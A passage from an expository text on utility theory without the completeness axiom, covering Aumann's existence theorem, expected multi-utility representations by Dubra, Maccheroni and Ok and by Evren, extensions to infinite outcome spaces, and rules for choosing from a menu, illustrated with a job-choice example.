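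Since K is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates it from −c. This gives us a utility function v that assigns every change in K a value of at least 0 and −c a negative value, so c has a positive value. So for each improvement c, there is a function that gives c a positive value and no improvement a negative one, though it may give other improvements a value of 0.

To combine these into one function, consider all the functions that give no improvement a negative value. With finitely many outcomes, we can choose finitely many of these functions and build all the others from them by rescaling, adding and subtracting. Let w be the sum of the chosen functions. None of them gives a negative value to any strict improvement c, so w can give c a value of 0 only if they all do. Every function built from them would then give c a value of 0 too. But at least one of the functions we are considering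 gives c a positive value, so w must give every strict improvement a positive value.

If she is indifferent to a change, w gives it a value of 0. Adding the change to an improvement gives another improvement, however small the original improvement was, so the change is a limit of improvements. The same is true of its opposite. Both therefore lie in K, so w gives each a value of at least 0. Since these values are negatives of each other, both are 0. This makes w an Aumann utility.

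If some outcomes are infinitely better than others, Aumann's condition fails, but his theorem is still useful for comparing the ordinary outcomes. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, considers a series of outcomes in which the slightest chance of any one outweighs everything ranked below it. Pascal's wager, with salvation as the top outcome, is the best-known case. Herzberg applies Aumann's theorem to the ordinary outcomes and represents each lottery by a list of numbers. If salvation is the only infinitely better outcome, a lottery that gives it with probability p and otherwise an ordinary lottery y has the value (p, (1 − p)u(y)). These values are compared by the chance of salvation first, and by the second number only when those chances are equal.

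### What the corrections changed

The existence result is Theorem A of the 1962 paper, and the 1964 correction concerns Theorems B and C. There, Aumann reported that Theorem B was false as stated but could be restored either by assuming that finitely many linear functions define the preference order or by replacing the continuity condition with one of two stronger versions from the 1962 paper. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction.

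The first remedy is easy to apply when an analyst has a finite list of answers. If we add only the comparisons that follow from the list by independence and transitivity, the resulting cone has finitely many flat sides, each described by one linear function. For the wedge, these sides are described by the inequalities b ≥ 0 and a + 0.4b ≥ 0. In general, however, a relation can satisfy Aumann's condition and still have a curved cone, which no finite set of linear functions can describe.

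In 2019, Aumann published a further one-page note on the paper, titled *Another Corrigendum*.

### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, Aumann's condition no longer guarantees a utility function, even for lotteries with only finitely many prizes each. To see why, we can change the earlier example so that a second prize protects each comparison from the condition. Let the outcomes be W, C, E and an endless list of further prizes F₂, F₃, F₄ and so on. Suppose that C ≻ W, and that for all whole numbers n and m from 2 upwards, C is worse than the following lottery:

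a chance 1/n of E, a chance 1/m of F_n, and otherwise W.

Let the relation contain only these comparisons and what follows from them by independence and transitivity. Again set u(W) = 0. The comparisons require u(C) < u(E)/n + u(F_n)/m. If we hold n fixed and let m grow without bound, the last term goes to 0, so u(C) ≤ u(E)/n. Letting n grow without bound then gives u(C) ≤ 0, which contradicts C ≻ W because u(W) = 0.

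Yet the relation satisfies Aumann's condition. The contradiction requires two successive limits, and the condition covers only a single limit along a line of mixtures. Any such line involves only finitely many of the prizes F_n, so it cannot capture the limit as n goes to infinity. With finitely many outcomes, a relation satisfying the condition could not lead to this contradiction, because a single line is enough to reach any limit of improvements.

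Kannai (1963), in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, had already found a preference order with no utility on a space of countable dimension. The lotteries in this example also have countable dimension, which is the smallest infinite dimension. Kannai also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for utilities to exist in various linear spaces.

McCarthy and colleagues prove that, on any mixture space of countable dimension, a quasipreference that satisfies independence and mixture continuity has an Aumann utility. In the example, mixture continuity would imply that, for every n, a lottery giving E with probability 1/n and W otherwise is at least as good as C, and then that W is at least as good as C.

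They also show that in every mixture space of uncountable dimension, some relation has an expected multi-utility representation but no Aumann utility. Their construction is easiest to picture as stochastic dominance over an uncountable sequence of outcomes, where each outcome is strictly better than all later ones and has an immediate successor. For each outcome, take the function that assigns 1 to that outcome and everything better, and 0 to the rest. Together, these functions represent dominance exactly. But a single order-preserving function would need a gap between each outcome's value and its successor's, and the real line cannot contain uncountably many non-overlapping gaps. The same obstacle rules out a utility function for the lexicographic order on the plane.

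### A weighted sum for compact sets of outcomes

An Aumann utility can exist even when the space of lotteries has uncountable dimension. Lotteries over all sums of money from $0 to $1 million form such a space, and a stronger kind of continuity is enough to guarantee an Aumann utility there. The set of sums is a compact metric space, meaning roughly that distances between outcomes are defined and every infinite sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to an outcome in the set.

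*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) showed that preferences over lotteries on such a space have an expected multi-utility representation if they satisfy independence and continuity. Continuity means that rankings hold in the limit even when both lotteries vary. A 2002 draft of the paper, circulated under the name Manolo, uses this representation to construct a continuous Aumann utility.

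Let U be a set of continuous functions that reproduces the preferences. We can shift each function so that it is never negative. Because the space is compact, there is a countable list v₁, v₂, v₃, ... of members of U that comes arbitrarily close to every function in U, and this list alone reproduces the preferences. Let ‖v_n‖ be the largest value of v_n, and define

w = the sum over n of 2⁻ⁿ v_n / (‖v_n‖ + 1).

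The denominators keep each fraction below 1, so the factors 2⁻ⁿ make the sum finite and continuous. If p ∼ q, every term has the same expectation under both lotteries, so w does too. If p ≻ q, no term has a higher expectation under q, and at least one has a higher expectation under p, so E_p[w] > E_q[w].

As in the finite case, the sum increases with every improvement, even though each function in it stays constant for some improvements. Compactness makes a countable list of functions sufficient, and the shrinking weights make the sum over the whole list converge.

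Manolo suggests that Aumann was too pessimistic about infinite sets of outcomes, partly because Aumann's counterexample concerned infinite sequences of numbers rather than lotteries. The example with the prizes F_n is about lotteries and satisfies Aumann's condition but still has no utility function, so moving to lotteries is not enough by itself. The draft attributes its result mostly to its stronger continuity condition, which seems right.

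### What one function can do, and what it adds

As with order-preserving functions on outcomes, a lottery that maximises an Aumann utility over a menu is always maximal, meaning that nothing on the menu is strictly better. Evren notes that this result requires only the strict-preference part of the definition, and says Aumann saw the result as the main merit of the approach.

If the person with the five jobs ranks lotteries by her two expected scores, u1 + u2 is an Aumann utility, and maximising it on a menu of A, C and the lottery L selects A. But C is also maximal, and selecting it from that menu requires a different Aumann utility, such as u1 + 2u2. Finding all the maximal options generally requires more than one function.

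Which of the many possible functions the linear programme returns can also depend on how the analyst words the questions. In the coherent list, we can replace the answer y ≻ 0.4x + 0.6z with 0.5y + 0.5z ≻ 0.2x + 0.8z. The two answers are equivalent under independence, since the new one only mixes each side of the old one equally with z. But mixing halves the difference in expected utility between the sides, so the programme now reaches its best margin at u(y) = 0.6 instead of 0.55. The lottery 0.57x + 0.43z, which she has never compared with y, therefore ranks above y in the first solution but below it in the second.

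An analyst who wants a safe recommendation can accept this arbitrariness, because either solution leads to a maximal option. It matters more if the analyst wants to predict her choices or describe her preferences. Manolo objects that nobody can recover the original relation from an Aumann utility. For example, if u(y) = 0.55, y ties with a lottery that gives x with a 55% chance and z otherwise, but her answers leave y unranked against every such lottery with a chance of x strictly between 40% and 70%.

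## Finding the set of utility functions that reproduces the order exactly

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that without completeness, utility would be a vector with many dimensions instead of a number. For the person with the five jobs, the utility of A would be the pair (80, 50), and one lottery would be at least as good as another when neither of its expected scores was lower. This is an expected multi-utility representation, and each coordinate of the vector corresponds to one function in the set. McCarthy and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern envisioned such a theory but did not develop it, although elsewhere the 1944 book calls it "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate assumption.

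### The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

The best-known existence theorem is due to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, whose paper first circulated in 2001 and appeared in a journal in 2004. Suppose the prizes form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from $0 to $1 million. A quasipreference over lotteries on these prizes satisfies independence and is closed if and only if there is a closed convex set U of continuous functions such that

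p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

As before, a relation is closed if its rankings hold in the limit, even when both lotteries vary. Lotteries converge when the expectation of every continuous function converges.

One direction of the proof is short. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities, so a ranking of lotteries by any one function satisfies independence, and so does a ranking that requires several functions to agree. The relation is also closed, because weak inequalities between expected utilities still hold in the limit.

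For the other direction, we build U from the relation. We start with the convex cone C that independence gives us, which contains p − q exactly when p ≿ q.

We need to show that C contains its own limits, which Leonetti identifies as the technical difficulty in theorems of this kind. A sequence in C consists of multiples λ_n(p_n − q_n), with p_n ≿ q_n for every n. If p_n and q_n converge to the same lottery while λ_n grows without bound, the multiples may still converge. The closedness of ≿ then shows only that this lottery is at least as good as itself, which doesn't establish that the limit of the multiples is in C.

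To avoid this problem, we remove whatever the two lotteries have in common. Suppose p gives a 99% chance of r and a 1% chance of s, while q gives a 99% chance of r and a 1% chance of t. By independence, p ≿ q implies s ≿ t, and p − q equals 0.01(s − t). We can write every member of C this way, as α(s − t), where s ≿ t, the lotteries s and t have no prizes in common, and α is the probability moved from t to s.

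In a convergent sequence of changes, α stays bounded. The lotteries form a compact space because the prizes do, so α, s and t all converge along some subsequence. Since the relation is closed, the limit of s is at least as good as the limit of t, so the limit of the changes is in C. With infinitely many prizes, a set can contain the limits of all its sequences without being closed, but a theorem of Krein and Šmulian shows that this cannot happen for convex sets in this setting.

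Now suppose p is not at least as good as q. Then p − q lies outside C, and a hyperplane separates it from C. The hyperplane corresponds to a continuous function u that assigns a nonnegative value to every change in C and a negative value to p − q. So u respects every ranking in the relation, and E_p[u] < E_q[u].

Let U be the set of all continuous functions that assign a nonnegative value to every change in C. If p ≿ q, every function in U gives p at least as much expected utility as q. If not, the previous step provides a function in U that gives p less expected utility than q. U therefore reproduces the relation, and U is closed and convex.

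Aumann's proof also uses separating hyperplanes, but it only needs functions such that each strict improvement raises at least one of them and lowers none. It then adds these functions into a single utility function. Here we need, for each ranking that the person does not have, a function that violates it. We have to keep these functions separate because their sum would not show which rankings are missing.

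### Which sets represent the same preferences

The set U in the proof is the largest possible, and much smaller sets often work. For any set U, let ⟨U⟩ be the set we get by adding all constant functions to U, taking all non-negative combinations, and then including all limits. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩.

Extending U to ⟨U⟩ does not change the order, because any ranking that holds for every function in U also holds for their combinations and limits, and constants do not affect comparisons. Conversely, suppose V contains a function v outside ⟨U⟩. A hyperplane separates v from ⟨U⟩, giving a change in probabilities that does not lower expected utility under any function in U but lowers it under v. U and V therefore rank some pair of lotteries differently.

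For the five jobs, {u1, u2}, {2u1 + 7, u2} and {u1, u2, u1 + u2} all represent the same preferences over lotteries. The infinite set of all sums u1 + αu2 with α positive also represents them, since u1 and u2 are limits of its members after rescaling. The ranks {r1, r2} represent the same order on the jobs but different preferences over lotteries, because no combination of u1 and u2 spaces the jobs as r1 does.

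The number of functions in a set therefore has no meaning in itself, and neither does the size of one function relative to another, but some facts about the spacing between utilities are meaningful. The gain from A to A+ is 1/8 of the gain from W to A under u1, and 1/5 under u2. The fraction lies between these values under every non-constant function in ⟨{u1, u2}⟩, so every representation of her preferences gives the same range.

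Averaging the functions is arbitrary because the resulting ranking can depend on how each function is scaled, and her preferences give no reason to choose one scale over another. Suppose an analyst weights the two functions equally after rescaling each so that W is 0 and A+ is 1. The average is then proportional to 2u1 + 3u2, which puts B above A by 340 to 310. If the analyst instead sets W to 0 and B to 1, the average is proportional to 8u1 + 5u2, which puts A above B by 890 to 800.

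Comparing the units of different functions requires further judgments. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) study groups in which each individual has complete preferences and some pairs also have complete joint preferences, which set a rate of exchange between their utility units. They assume that if two separate coalitions both prefer x to y, so does the combined coalition. The rates must then satisfy a "no arbitrage" condition. For example, if one unit for Ann is worth two for Bob, and one for Bob is worth three for Carol, then one for Ann must be worth six for Carol.

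### Why a range for each outcome is not enough

Recording only the range of utilities that each option can have might seem simpler. The following table shows the two scores rescaled so that W is 0 and A+ is 1.

| Option | u1/90 | u2/60 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| A+ | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Half A+, half B | 0.78 | 1.17 |

The gamble has a higher utility than C in both columns. The separate ranges don't show which option is better because they overlap, with C's utility running from 0.69 to 1.03 and the gamble's from 0.78 to 1.17. A set of functions records which utility of C goes with which utility of the gamble, and the ranges lose this information.

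Some theories do use intervals. Evren discusses one by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, which assumes an independence axiom for incomparability. The axiom implies that if three lotteries are all incomparable with one another, an even mixture of two of them is never better than the third. This rules out the preferences in the table, where A+, B and C are all incomparable with one another but the even mixture of A+ and B is better than C.

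### Requiring every function to agree strictly

In the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, p is strictly better than q when no function gives p a lower expectation and at least one gives it a higher expectation. Evren's version requires more:

- p ≻ q exactly when every function in U gives p a higher expectation than q.
- p ∼ q exactly when every function in U gives both lotteries the same expectation.

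If p has a higher expectation than the other lottery under some functions and the same expectation under the rest, the two lotteries are incomparable. The two versions differ only in such cases. The table compares job A, which scores 80 and 50, with three mixtures of A+ and B.

| Lottery | Expected scores | First version | Evren's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 A+ and 0.26 B | 79.6 and 65.2 | incomparable with A | incomparable with A |
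| 0.75 A+ and 0.25 B | 80 and 65 | better than A | incomparable with A |
| 0.76 A+ and 0.24 B | 80.4 and 64.8 | better than A | better than A |

On a compact metric prize space, Evren proves that a compact set of continuous functions represents a quasipreference in this stricter sense, with at least one strict preference, exactly when the relation meets the following conditions:

- Some lottery is strictly better than another.
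- Strict preference is open, so it survives small changes in either lottery.
- Strict preference and indifference each satisfy independence.
- If lotteries better than q come arbitrarily close to p, and so do lotteries worse than q, then p ∼ q.

The last condition rules out some incomparability that the other conditions allow. For example, suppose a lottery gives A+ and B with probability 31/70 each and W with probability 4/35. Its expected scores are both 62, the same as C's. Slightly reducing its chance of W makes it better than C, and slightly increasing that chance makes it worse, so the condition requires the lottery and C to be equally good. Every closed relation satisfies this condition, so it adds no requirement beyond those in the first version.

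In *Expected multi-utility representations*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2012) use what they call a "constructive" approach instead of convex analysis. According to Evren, they represent strict preference in the same way, but in finitely many dimensions and assuming a best and a worst lottery exist. They define weak preference separately, so their weak preference can be closed. It has a representation of the first kind, under which the second lottery in the table is at least as good as A.

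The compactness of U matters in Evren's theorem. Suppose we apply the strict rule to all the sums u1 + αu2 with α positive, a set that is not compact even after we rescale its members. The second lottery then counts as better than A, because its advantage under each sum is 15α, which is positive. This set gives exactly the strict preferences of the first version. If we add the limiting functions u1 and u2 to the set, the second lottery no longer counts as better than A, because the two tie under u1.

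Evren acknowledges that the stricter version has a normative disadvantage, because it may not rank p above q even when p is better under some functions and worse under none. This is hard to defend if u1 and u2 are two considerations that both matter to her, such as pay and the work itself, since the second lottery is as good as A by one and clearly better by the other. The stricter version makes more sense if each function is a complete way of valuing jobs that she might come to adopt, since someone who adopted u1 would be willing to take either option. The main practical advantage of the stricter version is that every function in the set is an Aumann utility.

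By Schmeidler's theorem, no compact set of Aumann utilities can represent an incomplete relation with strict preferences in the first sense. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, without compactness, a set of Aumann utilities can represent the relation in this sense exactly when the relation has both an expected multi-utility representation and at least one strictly increasing function that respects mixing. To build the set, we add small positive multiples of that function to every function in the representation, as with order-preserving functions on outcomes.

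### Testing a new comparison

The set of functions also shows whether a person's earlier answers settle a new question. For example, the answers x ≻ z, y ≻ 0.4x + 0.6z and 0.7x + 0.3z ≻ y are coherent. With u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0, they put u(y) between 0.4 and 0.7. The two extreme functions, with u(y) = 0.4 and u(y) = 0.7, represent everything that follows from these answers by independence and transitivity.

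An even mixture of x and y has an expected utility of 0.7 under the first function and 0.85 under the second. The next table compares it with several lotteries she has never considered.

| Compared with | Advantage if u(y) = 0.4 | Advantage if u(y) = 0.7 | The even mixture is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65x + 0.35z | 0.05 | 0.20 | better |
| 0.7x + 0.3z | 0 | 0.15 | better |
| 0.8x + 0.2z | −0.10 | 0.05 | incomparable |
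| 0.9x + 0.1z | −0.20 | −0.05 | worse |

Checking the extreme functions is enough because the difference in expected utility is linear in u. The difference for any function in between is a weighted average of the differences at the two extremes, so it cannot be negative unless at least one of them is.

When her answers settle a question, we can also derive the ranking directly from them. Replacing 0.65x + 0.35z with 0.5x + 0.5y changes the probabilities of x, y and z by (−0.15, 0.5, −0.35). This is half the change in her second answer, (−0.4, 1, −0.6), plus one twentieth of the change in her first, (1, 0, −1). By Farkas's lemma, such a combination exists whenever the test ranks one lottery at least as high as another. When two lotteries are incomparable, we can prove it by giving two utility functions in the set that rank them in opposite orders.

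The second row of the table shows why this test uses the first version of strict preference. The change from 0.7x + 0.3z to the even mixture is exactly half the change in her second answer, so she is committed to preferring the mixture. Under the stricter version, the tie at u(y) = 0.4 would make these two options incomparable. It would also make y incomparable with 0.4x + 0.6z, which contradicts her answer. To use the stricter version, the analyst would have to narrow the range of u(y), which would add comparisons that do not follow from her answers.

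Listing all the extreme functions is impractical when there are many outcomes. If twenty outcomes each have a separate range of possible utilities, there are 2²⁰ extreme functions, more than a million. Two linear programmes can replace the list. With the utilities of two strictly ranked outcomes fixed at 1 and 0, one programme finds the smallest value of E_p[u] − E_q[u] among all the functions that fit the answers, and the other finds the largest.

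| Smallest difference | Largest difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | above 0 | p is better |
| 0 | 0 | equally good |
| below 0 | above 0 | incomparable |
| below 0 | at most 0 | q is better |

If the result is "incomparable", the analyst can ask her which she prefers. If she prefers the even mixture to 0.8x + 0.2z, then u(y) must be above 0.6, and the range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7. If she prefers 0.8x + 0.2z, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.6. If she has no preference after thinking about it, the range stays the same, but the analyst learns that any set representing her preferences must contain functions that rank this pair differently. No later refinement should then move the whole range to one side of 0.6 unless she changes her mind.

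A finite list of answers always leads to finitely many extreme functions, but a whole preference relation may not. With three outcomes, three functions are always enough, because the cone of improvements lies in a plane and has at most two edges. With four outcomes, the changes in probability fill three dimensions, where the cone can be round. Describing a round cone takes infinitely many functions, and the test becomes a search over a curved set.

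### The algebraic approach of Shapley and Baucells

In 1998, before the work of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells proved a representation theorem that requires no notion of distance between prizes. McCarthy and colleagues explain that Shapley and Baucells place the mixture space inside a vector space, so that preferences again correspond to a convex cone of changes. Mixture continuity then means that if all of a line segment except an endpoint lies in the cone, the endpoint does too.

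In infinitely many dimensions, this is not enough to separate the cone from every point outside it. Shapley and Baucells therefore add a condition they call properness. A cone is proper if it contains some change c such that a small enough step from c, in any direction that combinations of the cone's members can produce, stays in the cone.

Suppose a change w lies outside the cone but in the space its members span. The line segment from c to w leaves the cone before reaching w, so we can choose a point w′ strictly between that exit and w. Because the cone has an interior point, the algebraic version of the hyperplane theorem gives a linear function that is non-negative on the cone, positive at c and at most zero at w′. The function is therefore negative at w, which is further along the same line. If w lies outside the space the cone spans, we can choose a linear function that is zero on that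 space and negative at w. Choosing a function in this way for every missing ranking produces the set.

Properness always holds in finitely many dimensions. For infinitely many, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok objected that it is hard to see what condition on preferences would justify such a technical requirement. McCarthy and colleagues answer by translating properness into a condition on preferences. A cone is proper exactly when one ranked pair of lotteries covers every other, up to a finite multiple.

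Properness requires a single pair of options whose improvement covers all others. Countable domination applies more widely because it allows a countable list of such pairs. Suppose options are bundles that contain non-zero amounts of only finitely many goods from an endless list, and one bundle is at least as good as another when it has at least as much of every good. An improvement in only the first ten goods, however large, cannot cover an improvement in the eleventh. The same problem arises for any finite number of goods, so no single pair covers all the others and properness fails. Countable domination holds, because every improvement is covered by one that adds a unit of each of the first n goods, for some n, and these form a countable list.

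Countable domination is still not necessary for a representation. If a bundle can contain non-zero amounts of all the goods at once, the amounts of each good reproduce the order exactly. But for any countable list of bundles, some bundle has more of the first good than the first bundle on the list, more of the second good than the second bundle, and so on. No bundle on the list is at least as good as this one. A similar argument with finite multiples shows that countable domination fails.

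### Beyond compact sets of prizes

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether their theorem would still hold for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from an arbitrary set. Leonetti shows that the answer depends on the size of the set, as it does for mixture continuity. Suppose that a sequence of lotteries converges to a limit when its expected utilities converge to the limit's under every possible utility function. Suppose also that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is weakly preferred to its counterpart in another, the first limit is weakly preferred to the second. Together with independence, this continuity condition guarantees a representation when the set of prizes is countable, but not when it is uncountable.

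A stronger continuity condition leads to a representation with bounded functions. Take a countable list of prizes z₁, z₂, z₃, ..., and let p_n give z_n with probability 1/n and W otherwise. Under any bounded function, the expected utility of p_n approaches that of W. The stronger condition therefore treats p_n as converging to W, and requires W to be at least as good as C if every p_n is. This excludes someone with u(W) = 0, u(C) = 1 and u(z_n) = n, for whom each p_n is exactly as good as C but W is worse. Leonetti proves that, on a countable set of outcomes, preferences satisfy independence and this continuity condition exactly when a set of bounded functions represents them.

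Strengthening the continuity assumption can also guarantee a representation for uncountable sets. Leonetti does this with a notion of closeness that Kannai had used for countable sets, and the resulting functions are non-zero on only countably many outcomes. Other extensions use a distance between prizes. Leonetti reports that Evren extended the theorem in 2008 to lotteries with compact support on σ-compact metric spaces, which covers bounded gambles over unlimited sums of money. Efe Ok and Weaver obtained a version for separable metric spaces with Lipschitz functions, whose values at two prizes differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

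Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Supplement to “Caution and Reference Effects”*, apply Evren's extension to people whose preferences are complete but violate independence. They keep only the rankings that hold under every mixture. They define p as robustly at least as good as q if λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ in (0, 1]. Under their axioms, these robust rankings form a quasipreference that satisfies independence and continuity, so a set of functions represents them.

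In their model of caution, a lottery is equivalent to some sure amount of money under each function in the set, and the person values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. A sure $1 million is worth $1 million under every function, so caution doesn't lower its value, but it can lower the value of a risky lottery. This can explain the preference for certainty in Allais's example. An incomplete relation can therefore help describe someone whose preferences are complete.

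The same work extends the weighted sum that produces an Aumann utility from a set of functions. The prizes are lists of quantities without upper or lower limits, so a function may have no largest value to divide by. But if every function rises with each quantity, its values at two opposite corners of a box bound its size everywhere in the box. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use larger and larger boxes to choose denominators that grow at least as fast as factorials. The sum then converges for every prize, and its expectation respects all strict preferences and indifferences between lotteries with bounded prizes.

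Leonetti also drops the assumptions of transitivity and continuity. A reflexive relation then satisfies independence exactly when there is a family of sets of functions such that p ≿ q if and only if every set in the family contains at least one function that gives p at least as high an expectation as q. If every set has one member, this is the usual unanimity rule. If there is only one set, a single favourable function is enough, which makes the relation complete but often intransitive. Savage's relation "is not preferred to" has this single-set form if strict preference requires every function to give the preferred option a strictly higher expectation.

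Several questions about continuity remain open. Leonetti's counterexamples for uncountable sets of outcomes satisfy continuity for sequences. He asks whether continuity for nets, which generalise sequences and can detect more limits, would guarantee a representation for every set of outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues show that mixture continuity is too weak for the compact metric spaces in the original theorem whenever there are infinitely many prizes. They do not know whether it would be enough to require that, for each lottery, the set of lotteries at least as good as it and the set of lotteries it is at least as good as are both closed.

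## Choosing from a menu

A set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences exactly and still not determine what she should choose. For example, suppose she is choosing among jobs A, B and C. One function in the set, u1, ranks A first, another, u2, ranks B first, and her preferences rank none of the three pairs.

### Three rules

Suppose again that she ranks lotteries by her two expected scores. She could follow any of these rules:

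- Maximality: take any option to which nothing else on the menu is strictly preferred.
- Best under some function: take any option that comes first under u1, u2 or some weighted average of them.
- One fixed function: settle on a single order-preserving function in advance and always maximise it.

Maximality permits all three jobs, but the best-under-some-function rule excludes C. If u1 has weight w and u2 has weight 1 − w, A scores 50 + 30w, B scores 80 − 30w, and C scores 62 whatever w is. The scores of A and B add up to 130, so at least one of them is always 65 or more, which beats C. If she fixes a single function, the result depends on which one she fixes. She chooses B under u1 + 2u2 and A under 2u1 + u2.

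Including the weighted averages can change which jobs the rule permits. A job with scores of 70 and 70 would rank behind A under u1 and behind B under u2, but ahead of both under their sum. The averages also keep the rule from depending on how the analyst writes the preferences down. The sets {u1, u2} and {u1, u2, u1 + u2} represent the same preferences, but without averages the rule would permit this job only if the analyst used the larger set.

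Fixing one function makes her choices consistent with each other, at the price of an arbitrary decision, since nothing in her preferences favours u1 + 2u2 over 2u1 + u2. The other two rules avoid that decision but allow odd patterns. She may take A when the menu is A and B, and take B when the menu is A+ and B, although she prefers A+ to A. (Making such choices one after another raises a further problem, the money pump.)

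Maximality and the best-under-some-function rule differ on C. An even mixture of A and B has expected scores of 65 and 65, so she prefers it to C. Evren credits Klaus Nehring with noticing in 1997 that a maximal option can be worse than a mixture of other options. In 2012 Yuval Heller proposed a stricter standard, under which choosing an option is rational only if no mixture of the options on the menu is better. Anyone can produce the mixture by flipping a coin, so on this view it is always available.

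Evren gives the example of an academic who must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing her tastes. One restaurant is excellent for vegetarian food, another is excellent for meat, and a third serves both but less well. If a meal at the third is worth less than half as much as a good match, tossing a coin between the two specialists has a higher expected value whatever the guest likes. This is persuasive because the guest has definite tastes, which the coin has an even chance of matching. The person choosing a job may have no such tastes. After the toss she will hold either A or B, and she prefers neither to C. So the case against C is only as strong as the case for valuing gambles over incomparable jobs by their expected scores.

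### Why maximal options come first under some average

A menu of lotteries is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Evren proves that an option on a convex menu is maximal exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some function in the set or some weighted average of those functions. The theorem requires the set of functions to be compact. It also depends on his definition of strict preference, under which p is better than q when every function gives p a higher expected utility.

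The interesting half of the proof shows that a maximal lottery q is best under some weighted average of the functions. Suppose there are two functions, and let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts by which a lottery p's expected utility exceeds q's under each. Each lottery on the menu then gives a point (a₁, a₂) in the plane. These points form a convex set, because the menu is convex and the expectation of a mixture is the average of the expectations. No point has two positive coordinates, because then p would be better than q. A straight line through the origin therefore separates the set from the positive quadrant, and any such line has the form wa₁ + (1 − w)a₂ = 0, with w between 0 and 1. Every lottery on the menu has a weighted advantage over q of at most zero, so q is best under the average with those weights.

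In the same picture, A's advantages over C are (18, −12) and B's are (−12, 18). Neither point lies in the positive quadrant, so C is maximal on the menu of three jobs. But their midpoint, (3, 3), does lie in the quadrant, so no line can separate A and B from it. Adding all mixtures to the menu makes the midpoint available, and C is no longer maximal. Under Evren's conditions, Heller's standard and the best-under-some-function rule therefore permit the same options on every menu.

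Evren describes a method for finding all the maximal options that works on any menu, even one that is not convex. The analyst takes an Aumann utility such as u1 + u2, sets a minimum for each score, and maximises the sum among the options that meet the minimums. With both minimums at 62, only C qualifies. Varying the minimums yields all the maximal options and no others. However, the method needs a minimum for each function in the set, which may contain infinitely many. Lagrange multipliers, the usual technique for constrained problems, can also fail here.

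### Ties, curved menus and narrow spikes

Maximising a single function in the set can also select an option that is not maximal. Suppose the menu consists of A and a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.75 and B otherwise. Both have an expected utility of 80 under u1, so someone who maximises u1 alone may choose A. But under u2 the lottery has an expected utility of 65 and A only 50, so A is strictly worse on Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's definition and therefore not maximal. On Evren's definition the two options are incomparable, so A is maximal.

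The obvious fix is to allow only averages that give both functions positive weight. Each of these is order-preserving, so any option that maximizes it is maximal. Evren notes that, by a result of Aumann's, every maximal option also maximizes some order-preserving function when the menu has finitely many flat sides, as it does when it consists of finitely many lotteries and their mixtures.

On a curved menu, the repair can exclude a maximal lottery. Suppose the menu contains every lottery whose pair of expected scores lies in the disc of radius 10 around (50, 50). A lottery at the rightmost point, (60, 50), is maximal because every other point has a lower first score. But it has the highest weighted score only when all the weight is on u1. With any positive weight on u2, however small, a point slightly further up the edge scores higher, because its second score has risen by much more than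 its first has fallen.

We can now add a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A+ and a one-third chance of W, which scores (60, 40), together with all the new mixtures. Under u1 alone, this lottery ties with the one at (60, 50), although it is plainly worse. Allowing a weight of zero therefore admits a bad option, but forbidding it excludes a good one. Evren uses an example of this form to argue that his stricter definition suits an analyst who wants to compute choices, even if it has disadvantages as a standard for the person making them.

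Evren's definition also makes choices more stable. If we raise A's first score above 80 by any amount, A is maximal on a menu with the lottery that scores 80 and 65. But at exactly 80, A is not maximal under the definition of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Under Evren's, a limit of maximal options is still maximal if it is on the limiting menu.

Compactness of the set of functions matters for a different reason. In another of Evren's examples, the prizes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the set contains every continuous function with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and all values between −2 and 2. The agent is sure that prize 1 is better than prize 0 but knows very little about the prizes in between. A lottery that has some chance of landing in every interval and no chance of landing on exactly 0 is maximal. Switching to any other lottery moves probability from some prizes to others, and some function in the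 set makes the switch a loss by giving values near 2 to the intermediate prizes that lose probability and near −2 to those that gain it.

But the lottery does not maximise the expectation of any function in the set. It has some chance of landing wherever a continuous function is below its maximum, so it can maximise that function's expectation only if the function is constant. A constant function would give 1 and 0 the same utility, although 1 is preferred to 0. The set is not compact because its functions can have ever narrower spikes, which do not converge to any continuous function.

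### Completing the ranking when a choice is due

Someone who has to choose can also extend her incomplete ranking to a complete one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe such a person by two preference relations. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete, but the subjective one is complete.

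In their model there is one utility function, and the gaps come from a set of probability distributions over uncertain events. One act is objectively at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. Two conditions connect the relations:

- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Default to certainty: if g is not objectively at least as good as some sure result, she strictly prefers the sure result.

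With transitivity and continuity, these conditions determine the complete ranking. Suppose the expected utility of g is exactly 40 under one distribution and higher under all the others. She ranks g at least as high as any sure result worth 40 or less, by consistency, and below any sure result worth more than 40, by default to certainty. So g is worth 40 to her, which is its lowest expected utility under any of the distributions.

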